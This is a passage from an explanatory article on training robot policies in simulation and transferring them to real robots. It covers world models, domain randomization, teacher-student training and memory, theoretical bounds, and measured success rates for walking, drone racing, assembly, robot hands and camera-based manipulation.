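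People could then steer the imaginary robot by remote control and record demonstrations without using the real one. The researchers trained policies for four of the real tasks and the MuJoCo task, using 100 demonstrations per task from either the world model or the original environment. They ran 10 trials for each real-world result and 100 for each MuJoCo result. The scores give partial credit, such as for grasping the mug without placing it on the plate.

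Averaged over the tasks, a policy type called Diffusion Policy scored 87.9% with world-model data and 90.3% with original data. Another, ACT, scored 76.2% and 73.6% respectively. The larger π0.5 scored 73.1% with world-model data, almost 16 points below its 88.8% with original data. The paper describes world-model data as comparable to real data, which fits the first two policies better than the third.

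The world model does not save robot time if engineers need only 100 demonstrations. Sato and colleagues' figures imply that an operator could record 100 real demonstrations of their block task in about an hour, while each world model required six hours of recording. The model is worth building if engineers use it for many more demonstrations or for repeated testing. When Wang and colleagues tested policies from 20 starting positions per task, scores in the world model closely tracked real scores but were slightly too high on three of the four tasks.

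World models and physics engines make different kinds of errors. A physics engine may use the wrong friction, but it applies the same equations in every situation, including ones nobody has recorded. It also keeps a list of the objects in the scene, so a mug can't vanish when the robot's hand covers it. A video model has no such list. When Wang and colleagues tested other world models over 19-second sequences, the robot's arms drifted out of position, objects moved incorrectly and small details disappeared.

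These errors can build up because the model treats its own predictions as observations. If each step enlarged an existing error by 1%, the error would be about seven times as large after 200 steps. Wang and colleagues reduced this buildup by adding a little noise to the earlier images during training, so that the model learned to predict well from imperfect inputs.

Noise does not help with events missing from the recordings. A world model trained without falls has no data on what a fall looks like, which may be why the policies in Singh's ANYmal experiments fell or stood still. Wang and colleagues faced less of this risk because they restricted the robot's movements in some tasks, started their tests from situations like those in the training data, and had people steer the robot when collecting demonstrations. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test, because it tends to exploit a simulator's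 errors.

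## How can a policy be trained to cope with an inaccurate simulator?

Engineers can't remove every error from a simulator, so they also train policies to tolerate the errors that remain. The most common method is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's settings throughout training.

### Training in many simulators

At the start of each simulated attempt, the software draws a list of parameters ξ, such as the mass of the robot's arm, the friction of the floor and the delay of the motors. It draws them from a distribution p(ξ) that the engineers have chosen. Training then searches for the policy with the highest average return over all the draws:

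π* = arg max E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π in a simulator with parameters ξ, E is the average over the draws, and "arg max" is the policy that maximizes this average. A policy that relies on one exact friction value scores badly in most of the simulators, so training favors behavior that works in many of them. The engineers hope the real robot will behave like another of these simulators.

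In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to camera images. They trained a network to locate objects on a table, using crude simulated images with random colors, patterns, lighting and camera positions. Color was random, so the network had to recognize objects by their size and shape. Its average error was about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using the network picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes. Accuracy dropped sharply when the team trained with fewer than 1,000 textures.

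*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) extended the method to physics, with 95 random parameters for an arm that pushes an object to a target. A policy trained without randomization succeeded in 51% of simulated attempts and no real ones. With randomization, the policy succeeded in 83% of simulated attempts and 67% of real ones. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomization or sensor noise survived simulated rides about as often as the other policies, but the real bicycle vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

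Randomizing a simulator's parameters can't directly represent an effect that its equations leave out. Engineers therefore often push the simulated robot with random forces as well, so that the policy learns to recover from disturbances whatever their cause. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) cites a finding by Valassakis and colleagues that this simple method can compete with policies that adapt while they run.

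*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared the effects of varying five simulator settings for vision-language-action models. Varying the camera position and the table height raised success rates on real robots more than varying the background, the lighting or the clutter on the table, and varying all five worked best.

### The cost of wide ranges

Randomization makes training slower. In *Generalizing from simulation*, Peng, Pinto and colleagues report that randomizing the physics made training take three times as long. Randomization can also make the finished policy worse at any particular task.

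The sliding block from the earlier example now has to stop after 10 cm on tables whose friction coefficient μ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. A push tuned to μ = 0.5 releases the block at 0.99 m/s, so it slides 16.7 cm on the most slippery table and 7.1 cm on the roughest.

If the robot gets only one push on an unknown table, randomization barely helps. If all values of μ in the range are equally likely and the reward penalizes the squared error, the best release speed is 0.93 m/s. This is slightly slower than before, because overshoots on slippery tables are larger than undershoots on rough ones. The typical (root-mean-square) error falls only from 2.7 to 2.4 cm. On a table with μ = 0.5, where the original push landed the block exactly on target, the new push stops it at 8.9 cm.

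Robots with many joints show a similar effect. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three widths of randomization for a walking humanoid. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) likewise found that a little randomization often helped and that more could undo the gain. The best width depended on both the task and the training algorithm, so engineers can't rely on a standard value.

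The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. If the engineers could narrow μ to between 0.45 and 0.55, the original push would miss by at most 1.1 cm.

### Why memory helps

The robot can do much better if it gets a second push on the same table. If the first push released the block at 0.99 m/s and it slid 16.7 cm, then μ must be 0.3, and a release at 0.77 m/s will stop the next block at 10 cm. The policy can learn to make this adjustment without containing the friction formula, but it needs a record of the first slide and practice on many tables, where pushing more gently after a long slide earns a higher reward. Training on only one table wouldn't teach the policy to use the record, because every first slide would be the same.

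Engineers can provide this memory by giving the network its last few readings and commands, or by using a recurrent network, which passes a set of numbers from each step to the next. In the 2017 pushing experiments, memory raised the success rate from 83% to 91% in simulation and from 67% to 89% on the real arm.

### Automatic randomization and the Rubik's Cube hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a policy with memory in a simulator whose parameters varied randomly over very wide ranges. The researchers could not simulate the cube accurately, because its pieces press on each other, flex and snap into place. They roughly matched the simulated cube to a real one and relied on randomization to cover the remaining differences.

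Choosing ranges by hand had previously taken them months, so they automated it:

1. Start with a single simulator, set to values measured on the real hand.
2. Pick one parameter and fix it at one end of its current range. Draw the others at random and test the policy.
3. After enough tests at that end, average the scores. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outward. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inward.
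4. Meanwhile, keep training the policy on simulators drawn from the current ranges.

The ranges therefore widen only when the policy can handle them. In simulated tests, policies learned much more slowly when the ranges were wide from the start.

The team tested its policies on two tasks: turning a block to a series of requested orientations, and carrying out a fixed scramble of the cube. The scramble took 43 moves (26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube) and is as hard for the hand as solving the cube from that state. The table gives the average number of goals or moves completed before a failure, capped at 50. Each real-world result comes from ten trials.

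| Training | Block, simulated | Block, real | Cube, real | Full scrambles, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, about two weeks | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | 40.5 | 13.3 | 3.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, largest runs | 46.7 | 32.0 | 26.8 | 2 of 10 |

Two successes in ten trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for the success rate. The best policy also used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, it never finished the scramble in ten trials and got halfway in only two.

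The first two rows are the fairest comparison because those policies had equal training time and computing power. Automatic ranges did far better on the block but only slightly better on the cube. This comparison still favors the automatic method somewhat, because the team had tuned the manual ranges to an earlier version of its hardware and simulator. The largest cube run trained for months on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, so the extra training may explain its success as much as the wider ranges do.

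Randomization made a clearer difference to the camera system. Without it, the network that located the cube misjudged its orientation by 4° in simulation and 129° in reality. Randomization changed those errors to 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° in reality.

The researchers also checked whether the policy used its memory to adapt. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube averaged about 5.6 seconds, and later flips averaged about 4. Part of this speedup could come from the cube settling into a better position. But when the team erased the policy's memory partway through a trial and left the cube where it was, the next flips were slower, then sped up again. The policy also partly adapted when a joint stopped working mid-trial.

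### Teachers that know the simulator's settings

A policy with memory has to learn, from rewards alone, how to infer the friction and how to act on it. Teacher-student training splits this into two easier problems. It uses privileged information, facts the simulator contains but the real robot can't measure directly, such as the exact friction or the position of a hidden object.

Engineers first use reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy that receives the privileged information. Then they train a student to produce the same commands from the current and past readings that the real robot will have. Only the student runs on the robot. In the block example, the teacher would receive μ and learn the right release speed for each table. The student would receive the distances that earlier blocks slid and learn to produce the teacher's speed from them.

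The weakness of this method is that the teacher never has to find anything out. It can push correctly on its first attempt, so a student that only copies it never sees a test push. The hidden counter in Rayyan and colleagues' bowl-fetching script caused a related problem. One remedy is to let the student learn from rewards as well as from the teacher. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a humanoid walking policy that Radosavovic and colleagues trained this way.

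OpenAI didn't use a teacher. During reinforcement learning, a second network estimates how much more reward the policy will receive, and the training algorithm uses these estimates to evaluate the policy's actions. OpenAI gave this second network the exact state of the simulated hand and cube, but gave the policy only noisy measurements. The real robot runs only the policy, so it doesn't need the exact state.

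Rapid motor adaptation is a variant for legged robots in which the student learns to estimate the robot's circumstances instead of copying commands. In simulation, one network compresses privileged information, such as friction and the weight of a load, into a short list of numbers, which the walking policy receives along with its sensor readings. Another network then learns to estimate the list from the robot's recent movements and commands. On the real robot, the policy uses this estimate instead, and the estimate changes as conditions change.

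A robot that walks onto ice can therefore adjust its gait without further training, if its training included slippery ground. But the estimate depends on recent motion, so the robot may have to slip a little before it can respond.

### Choosing sensors and commands that transfer

Engineers can also keep the least realistic parts of the simulation away from the policy. Aljalbout and colleagues report that depth images usually transfer better than color images, because color depends on lighting and materials that are hard to simulate. But depth cameras have their own errors, such as the holes that the ANYmal researchers had to imitate, and a policy that receives only depth images can't sort objects by color. Engineers can instead use a separate network to reduce each image to a few positions and angles, as OpenAI did with the cube. The policy then has to cope with errors in those numbers, but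 these errors are easier to imitate in training than errors in whole images.

The type of command also matters, as it did for the bowl-fetching robot. In other studies of robot arms, commanding joint speeds worked well. With any type of command, a fast controller on the robot can correct small movement errors before the next command arrives.

Many teams also subtract reward for large or abruptly changing commands, since real motors reproduce smooth movements more faithfully. Some restrict the robot to slow movements, which makes transfer easier because delays and errors in the simulated forces matter less, but also reduces how much work the robot can do per hour.

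### Training on simulated and real data together

If engineers have some real demonstrations, they can mix them with simulated ones. This method, sim-and-real co-training, usually minimizes a weighted sum of two errors:

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

L_sim and L_real measure how far the policy's commands differ from the simulated and real demonstrations, and α is the share of simulated examples in training. Setting α to 1 means training on simulation alone, for zero-shot transfer (*HyperSim*, 2026). *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) uses the same formula for robots that work from camera images.

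The share of real data matters because simulated demonstrations usually far outnumber real ones. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) combined 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones. If engineers simply pool 50 real demonstrations with 2,000 simulated ones, only 2.4% of the training examples are real, and the policy mostly learns to fit the simulator. The study therefore also tested mixtures in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the examples were real.

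*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) suggests a range for the share of real data in training. The lower end is the share that results from simply pooling all the demonstrations, and the upper end is roughly the square root of the ratio of real to simulated demonstrations. With 50 real and 2,000 simulated demonstrations, the range is 2.4% to about 16%. This assumes that both sets cover the task evenly and resemble the robot's current situation equally well. Simulated data often fails the second condition, so engineers still have to test several mixtures on the robot.

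### What theory proves about randomization

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved limits on the shortfall of a policy trained with domain randomization. The shortfall is the difference between the policy's return on the real robot and the return of the best possible policy for that robot. It is not the same as the policy's performance gap.

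Suppose a run has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can't exceed H. The engineers randomize over M simulators with equal probability, and one of these matches reality exactly. If training finds the policy with the best average return, and that policy can use memory, then its shortfall is at most on the order of

D √(M³ H log(MH))

Here D is an upper limit on the average number of steps the robot needs to get from any situation to any other. Apart from the logarithm, the limit on the total loss grows with the square root of H, so making a run 100 times as long cuts the limit on the loss per step to about a tenth. The policy can use its early steps to identify which simulator it is in and then act accordingly. Without memory it can't do this, and in the worst case the loss per step doesn't shrink as runs get longer.

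Part of the proof assumes there is a policy that explores cleverly and has a shortfall of at most C in every simulator. The policy with the best average return must then have an average shortfall of at most C too. Each of the M simulators has weight 1/M in that average, and no shortfall is negative, so the shortfall in the simulator that matches reality is at most M times C.

The assumptions are demanding. One of the simulators has to match reality, which is impossible if they all use the same faulty contact model. The robot also has to be able to recover from any situation, but a hand that drops its cube can't pick it up again. Without this second assumption, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H.

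The limit is also very loose. Ten possible values for each of three parameters make 1,000 simulators. With 1,000 simulators and a D of 10, the limit falls below H only after 100 billion steps (ignoring constants and the logarithm), which would take 63 years at 50 steps a second. The theorem helps explain why memory matters, but it can't predict how well a particular robot will work.

In practice, randomization usually draws simulator parameters from continuous ranges, which allow infinitely many simulators. Chen and colleagues extend their result to this case by assuming that similar simulators give similar returns and that some draws land close to reality. The main term of the limit is then divided by the probability of drawing a simulator that close. Doubling the width of ten independent ranges makes that probability about 1,000 times smaller, so the guarantee becomes much weaker.

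*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee et al., 2025) shows how the ranges should depend on data. It covers systems that follow linear equations with unknown coefficients. Engineers estimate the coefficients from N experiments, then design a controller in one of three ways. They can treat the estimates as exact, minimize the average cost over a range around them (domain randomization), or minimize the worst-case cost in that range.

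With enough data, randomization makes the performance loss from imperfect knowledge shrink in proportion to 1/N, the best possible rate, where N is the number of experiments. The width of the randomization range has to shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many experiments should halve it. If the range stays wide, the formula includes an additional loss that more data doesn't remove. Designing for the worst case works better when data is scarce, because it can keep a system stable even with rough estimates. For the block, the worst-case choice is a release speed of 0.91 m/s, which misses by 4 cm on both the most slippery and the roughest table.

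Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the best policy. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami et al., 2025) proves that a standard training method finds the best controller for a sample of linear systems, as long as the systems don't differ too much. Walking and grasping involve abrupt contacts, so these linear results don't cover them.

Engineers can also fit the whole distribution p(ξ) to recordings of the real robot, or ask a language model to propose the ranges. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) proves that a fitted distribution narrows to the true parameters as the number of recordings grows, so with unlimited data, randomization becomes system identification. The proof assumes that one of the simulators matches the real robot and that different parameters produce distinguishable recordings.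 It also treats the parameters as fixed, so it doesn't apply to a table whose friction varies from place to place.

None of these results guarantees safety. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which every simulator is extremely close to reality, yet the randomized policy breaks a safety limit. The action with the highest reward slightly exceeds the limit in reality but stays within it in simulation, so training picks it whatever distribution of simulators the engineers use. A stricter limit during training would have ruled it out in this example.

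## How well does transfer work for walking, flying and handling objects?

Researchers can't yet predict from theory how often a particular robot will succeed, so they run the robot and count its successes. The results depend on the task. Policies trained in simulation can make real robots walk with no further training, and one has beaten champion drone pilots. For handling objects, success rates range from close to zero to 97%. They are highest for robots that do one narrow task, such as inserting a known part, and lowest for robots that have to use cameras to recognize and handle varied objects.

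### Walking

Zero-shot transfer has become routine for walking. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trained a policy for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, in 4,096 simultaneous simulations on one GPU. The simulations varied the friction under the feet between 0.4 and 1.1, along with other settings. The policy then ran on the real robot without further training.

Zero-shot transfer can still depend on data from the real robot, which the team used here to build the simulator. They recorded the Go1's joints while a policy was running and trained a small network to predict the motors' torque, much as Hwangbo and colleagues had done for ANYmal. Before they added this network, they had serious trouble with transfer.

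Most teams test their own mix of techniques on their own robot, which makes it hard to tell which techniques matter. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, compared them on a single humanoid, in simulation and on the hardware. They examined six choices:

- randomizing the simulated dynamics
- giving the policy a history of past states
- modeling sensor noise, bias and delay
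- selecting which measurements the policy receives
- disturbing the robot during training
- changing the size of the network

Using one robot rules out the common mistake of thinking a technique is essential when it only compensates for one machine's motors or sensors.

Walking studies often report speed, energy use or tracking error instead of a success rate, so they are hard to compare with studies of other tasks. Navigation studies do count successes. NVIDIA describes COMPASS, a system presented at the 2026 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) that was trained entirely in simulation to steer robots around obstacles to a destination. It succeeded in about 80% of 20 real trials on wheeled robots and humanoids (95% confidence interval roughly 56% to 94%). These trials tested route choice as well as movement.

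### Drone racing

In 2022, an autonomous drone called Swift became the first to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races. Its developers, who described it in *Nature* in 2023, trained its control policy by reinforcement learning. They also used data from a motion-capture system, which most places don't have, to correct the drone's estimates of its own position.

Later teams removed that requirement. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025), which used a stereo camera, outperformed professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment and was competitive with a champion in one without it. The drone in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) used one ordinary camera and its motion sensors. In April 2025, it won a time trial against other autonomous drones in Abu Dhabi, then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The course went twice through 11 gates, each 1.5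 meters wide, and the drone reached speeds of up to 100 km/h. Its best time was 16.56 seconds, while the fastest time listed for a human in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. The results list no times for the three champions in the heats they lost.

The drone's policy is a small network, trained in simulation, that sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. A separate network finds the gates in each camera image, and other software combines these detections with a model of the drone to estimate the drone's position. The policy does not receive the images themselves. After a crash or repair, the team recalibrated the camera angle using recordings from a slower, safer flight.

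Bahnam and colleagues trained several drone policies, some faster and some safer. The most reliable one succeeded in 38 of 43 real flights (88.4%). In simulation, every policy succeeded in about 90% of 100 flights, even when the drone's physical parameters varied by up to 30%. Simulated completion times closely matched the real ones. Simulated crash rates were less informative because the simulator didn't accurately model errors in estimating position from images, and these errors caused some of the real crashes.

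### Precise assembly

Some of the best results for handling objects have come from assembly, even though it depends on the contact forces that simulators get wrong. NVIDIA researchers presented two assembly systems at ICRA in 2026.

The first, *Refinery* (2025), takes policies that each insert one particular part and gives them extra practice in simulation, focusing on starting positions where their success is uncertain. On the real robot, it starts each insertion from a position that is likely to work, judging by the simulated trials. *Refinery* tested ten pairs of parts on an arm with a two-finger gripper, with ten real trials per pair for each version of the policies. All transfers were zero-shot.

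| Version | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original policies | 85.0% | 76 of 100 |
| With extra practice | 94.7% | 92 of 100 |
| With extra practice and chosen starting positions | 97.5% | 97 of 100 |

The performance gap shrank from 9 points to less than 1 as the policies improved, probably because a policy that barely manages a task in simulation has no margin for the simulator's errors. On the pair with the lowest real score, the original policy succeeded in 56% of simulated trials and two of ten real ones. The final version succeeded in 98% of simulated trials and nine of ten real ones.

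The robot was less reliable on longer jobs. It also assembled three products, which took four, seven and five steps. It completed 146 of the 160 individual steps (91%), but finished the whole product without help in only 8, 6 and 5 of 10 attempts, respectively. For the seven-step product, 65 of 70 steps succeeded. If each step succeeds independently at that rate, the chance of completing all seven is (65/70)⁷, or about 60%, which matches the 6 successes in 10. Simulation had predicted 98%. Some failures occurred because parts slipped in the gripper or the robot pushed earlier parts out of place. The 3D-printed parts also flexed and did not always match their digital models.

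The second system adds a short period of training on the real robot. In *SPARR*, Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) chose ten insertion tasks on which simulated success exceeded 99%. For the four tasks whose exact real rates they list, success on the real robot before any further training was 65% to 80%. They then kept the simulation-trained policy fixed and spent half an hour on the real robot training a second network, which adjusts each movement using images from cameras on the robot's wrist. Success rose to between 95% and 100%, with 20 trials per task, and the average insertion took about 30% less time. Nobody had to demonstrate the task or intervene during training.

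The team also reused the policies on different parts from a test board made by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Zero-shot success was 40% to 70%. After training on the real robot, success rose to 80% for a round peg, whose hole was hard to see on the reflective board, and 100% for a rectangular one.

*SPARR* and *Refinery* both tested the same earlier training method on two shared tasks. In *Refinery*, the method succeeded in 9 of 10 real trials on one task and 10 of 10 on the other. In *SPARR*, Guo and colleagues measured 13 of 20 and 16 of 20. Part of the difference could be chance, but Guo and colleagues also added errors of up to 1 mm to the target position to imitate a camera's mistakes. Success rates therefore depend on how hard the test is as well as how good the policy is.

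### Robot hands with several fingers

A hand with several fingers can turn an object without putting it down, but it makes many more contacts than a gripper does. Picking things up already works fairly well. In *DexGrasp-Zero* (2026), a policy trained in simulation controlled three different hands. Each hand tried to grasp ten objects, including a wine glass, a spray bottle and a toy dog, in five positions. The hands succeeded in 44, 43 and 36 of 50 trials.

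Success drops when the hand has to do something else while holding an object. *HANDFUL* (2026) tested this using movements collected in simulation, with 15 real trials per task. The hand completed both stages in 10 trials when the second stage was pushing another object, 8 for pressing a button, 6 each for twisting a knob and pulling a drawer, and 4 for picking up a second object.

Assembly with a hand is harder still. In *Play2Perfect*, Lum, Kedia and colleagues (2026) used a five-fingered hand with 22 joints, mounted on an arm. They first trained a policy in simulation to move blocks and cylinders into random positions and orientations, then trained it on specific assembly tasks. The policy learned each task in about two to five hours, while policies that skipped the first stage had no successes after 24 hours.

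The policies transferred zero-shot, but their success depended on how tightly the parts fitted. The hand inserted a T-shaped peg in 10 of 10 trials with 10 mm of clearance, 9 of 10 with 2 mm and 6 of 10 with 0.5 mm. It succeeded slightly more than half the time at assembling a beam from several parts and at screwing in a furniture leg. The gear that Guo and colleagues inserted with a gripper had 0.005 to 0.014 mm of clearance, at least 35 times tighter than the hand's tightest fit.

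OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand showed in 2019 that simulation training could produce complex finger movements, but it finished only 2 of 10 full scrambles. Many newer demonstrations don't report how many attempts succeeded. *HandsOn* (2026), for example, explicitly presents its videos of a real hand as qualitative evidence and gives no success rate or comparison with training on real data.

### Varied objects seen through cameras

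Zero-shot results are lowest when a policy has to find, recognize and handle different objects from camera images. *AffordSim* (2026) trained five policies only on simulated data and tested them on a real Franka arm, with ten trials for each of four tasks. The best policy, a version of π0.5, succeeded in 25% of its trials. It put a banana on a plate in 4 of 10 trials, poured from a scoop in 3, put a cup on a shelf in 2 and hung a mug on a rack in 1. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), a policy trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task averaged 35% on four tasks, also with ten trials each.

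More realistic simulated images improve transfer. *GSWorld* (2025) trained policies by reinforcement learning in a photorealistic simulator. The policies grasped a banana in 30% of real attempts and tidied a table in 20%, compared with 0% and 5% after training in an ordinary simulator. To isolate the effect of image quality, the study used almost no randomization, which probably kept both sets of scores low.

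*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* ran more than 10,000 real trials with two-armed robots and also found that realistic rendering and physics improved transfer, but with diminishing returns. Changing the simulated scene at every time step worked better than changing it once per attempt, because the policy's attention shifted from the background to the relevant objects.

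Clutter can also ruin transfer. NVIDIA reports that PEEK, a system that hides irrelevant parts of the image, improved one simulation-trained policy's real-world accuracy 41-fold. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the policy's original accuracy must have been below 2.5%.

Some systems do much better on narrower problems. Grasp-MPC, another of NVIDIA's ICRA systems, learned to grasp from 2 million simulated movements involving 8,000 objects. It keeps correcting the hand's path as the hand approaches an object. On real robots, it grasped unfamiliar objects from cluttered tables and shelves about 75% of the time, compared with 41% for an earlier method.

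Robots succeed less often when they have to handle a wider variety of objects. When Rayyan and colleagues extended their humanoid from fetching bowls to fetching many kinds of object, its success rate in simulation fell from 83% to 62%. The real robot fetched several kinds of object, but noticeably less reliably than when it fetched only bowls.

### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

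A walking robot usually touches only the floor, and only with its feet, so the simulator needs a reasonable model of just one kind of contact. Randomizing the friction covers much of the remaining difference from reality. A robot that handles objects meets a new combination of shape, weight and surface with each object, and its fingers may touch the object in several places at once. Rayyan and colleagues add that building the objects and rooms in the simulator takes engineers considerable work.

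Walking also corrects itself. Suppose an error in the simulator adds 1° of unwanted lean at every step, and the policy removes half the lean it had at the start of the step. The lean after step n + 1 is then

xₙ₊₁ = 0.5xₙ + 1

and it levels off at 2° however long the robot walks. A robot that knocks over a cup can't correct the mistake on its next movement unless it has also learned to pick up fallen cups. Placement matters less in walking, too. A foot that lands 1 cm from its target will usually still support the robot, but a peg that is 1 cm off misses its hole.

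Finally, a robot can walk on ordinary ground using only its joint and motion sensors, which are much easier to simulate than a camera, but handling varied objects usually requires images. Rayyan and colleagues' bowl-fetching policy stopped working on the real robot when they changed only the network that processed its images. The racing drone's policy received position estimates, and the errors that the simulator missed also came from the camera system.

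These advantages shrink as movement becomes more demanding. A robot that climbs or jumps onto obstacles needs to see them, and Gao and colleagues needed real recordings to correct their simulator for energetic kicks and jumps.

### Can simulation supply the data that manipulation needs?

Developers of general-purpose robot policies have relied mainly on training data from people steering real robots. Physical Intelligence's training data for π0 and π0.5 includes more than 10,000 hours of real robot experience. These recordings capture real friction, camera images and contact. Contact matters most because, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, simulators' contact errors are especially harmful when robots handle objects.

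The argument for simulation is that it can produce large amounts of robot data at low cost. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a set of 1.7 million simulated demonstrations, equal to 5,704 hours of robot experience. Generating it took about 6,500 hours of GPU time. The computing cost $2 to $5 per hour of robot data, or roughly $11,000 to $29,000 in total.

A single GPU produced about 53 minutes of robot data per hour. Ai2 estimates that a human operator produces about 20 minutes, because of mistakes and the time needed to reset the scene. If an operator earns $20 an hour, an hour of real data costs $60 in wages alone, and every additional operator needs another robot. Lum and colleagues also point out that people who steer a robot hand usually can't feel what it touches, which makes it hard to demonstrate assembly.

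*MolmoB0T* also contains the best head-to-head test, which compared the paper's simulation-trained policy with π0.5 on a Franka arm in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. Each policy was tested 120 times on moving a named object into or onto another. The simulation-trained policy succeeded in 95 trials (79.2%) and π0.5 in 47 (39.2%).

Those two policies differed in design as well as data, so the team also trained a policy on only simulated data, using the same architecture as π0, the predecessor of π0.5. It succeeded in 46.7% of trials, while π0 itself, trained on real data, succeeded in 9.2%. Because the two share an architecture, the improvement must come mostly from the training data.

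The test shows that simulation alone can be enough for picking up and placing rigid objects. It is weaker evidence about how simulated and real data compare in general, because the simulated demonstrations for this arm covered only the skills tested, picking and placing, while the real data covered a wider range of tasks. The margin also varied by room, with the simulation-trained policy scoring 87% against 10% in the bedroom but 70% against 63% in the kitchen.

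Scale may explain why this policy did much better than those in *AffordSim* and similar studies, although the tasks also differed. In a separate *MolmoB0T* experiment, success at picking up real objects rose as the number of simulated demonstrations increased from 10,000 to 50,000. Using more simulated houses with the same number of demonstrations made little difference.

The same approach did poorly on real doors. A policy that opened 77.7% of simulated doors opened real ones in 2 of 9 trials. Hardware faults affected five of those trials, so the result is weak evidence about the simulator. Xue and colleagues' specialized door-opening policy had achieved an 83% success rate on real doors.

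Many engineers combine simulated and real data. Three 2026 studies measured how much simulated data helps when added to a fixed number of real demonstrations: *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, *Getting Out and Getting Back* and *InstructMove*.

| Study | Task | Real demonstrations | Success with real data only | Success with simulated data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* | Moving a chess king | 128 | 2 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
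| *Getting Out and Getting Back* | Handling objects on a moving belt | 100 | 26 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| *InstructMove* | Lifting a named object | 200 | 11 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

In the belt experiment, two other policies trained on 1,000 real demonstrations succeeded in 41 and 44 of 50 trials. Adding 1,500 simulated demonstrations to 100 real ones therefore worked about as well as collecting 900 more real ones.

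*InstructMove* also compared equal amounts of simulated and real data. The robot reached the correct object in 26 of 50 trials after training on 200 simulated demonstrations, compared with 19 after training on 200 real ones, though this difference could be chance. It lifted the object in 11 trials either way, so the simulated data gave no advantage when the robot had to grip something.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about tasks with complicated contact. The assembly results show that simulated contact can be accurate enough for tight fits, and *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) argues the same for force-sensitive work with a five-fingered hand. But each policy in *Refinery* handled only one known pair of rigid parts, and no comparable test shows a general-purpose policy learning many contact-heavy tasks from simulation alone.

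Soft objects are another open area. *MolmoB0T* left them out because they are hard to simulate accurately. NVIDIA describes a robot that learned to sweep branches aside using thousands of simulated trees and then did so with real branches, but the company gives no success rate. *MolmoB0T* proposes using simulation for whatever it can reproduce well and having people collect real data for the rest.

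### From successful trials to factory work

Guo and colleagues say that industrial users typically require success rates of at least 95%. *Refinery* reports 97 successes in 100 trials, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 99%, so the true rate could be below that requirement. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of 83%.

A production line may need a success rate far above 95%. If a robot inserts a part every 10 seconds and succeeds 97% of the time, it fails about 11 times an hour, and a person or machine has to clear each failure. To fail only once in an eight-hour shift, it would have to succeed in 2,879 of 2,880 attempts, or 99.97%. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 8,600 attempts without a failure, which is 24 hours of continuous work for one robot.

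Robots also need to work quickly, which success rates don't measure. The robot that moved chess kings ran at a third of the speed of the human demonstrations because its policy took time to compute each command. In *LABIT* (2026), a benchmark based on industrial assembly, a real robot took an average of 32 minutes to assemble one product, mainly because the researchers kept it slow for safety. Its insertions succeeded 82.3% of the time on average, and its screwing operations 80%. One step, which involved turning and aligning a housing, never succeeded.

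The *LABIT* robot grasped every part because a feeder always presented the parts in the same position. Factories can often make a robot's job easier in this way, so a policy that fails in a cluttered kitchen may still be useful on a production line. But engineers have to design feeders and fixtures for each product, and the policy may still be sensitive to small changes. In *LabVLA* (2026), a robot arm trained on simulated data and 50 real demonstrations per task poured liquid successfully in 86% of trials. The success rate fell to 72% when the researchers added clutter and moved the target.

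## Can a simulator predict which policy will do best on the robot?

Engineers usually save several copies of a policy, called checkpoints, during training, and the last one is not always the best. Testing 20 checkpoints 50 times each takes 1,000 robot trials. If a simulator could reliably identify the worst 15, engineers would need only 250 trials to test the other five.

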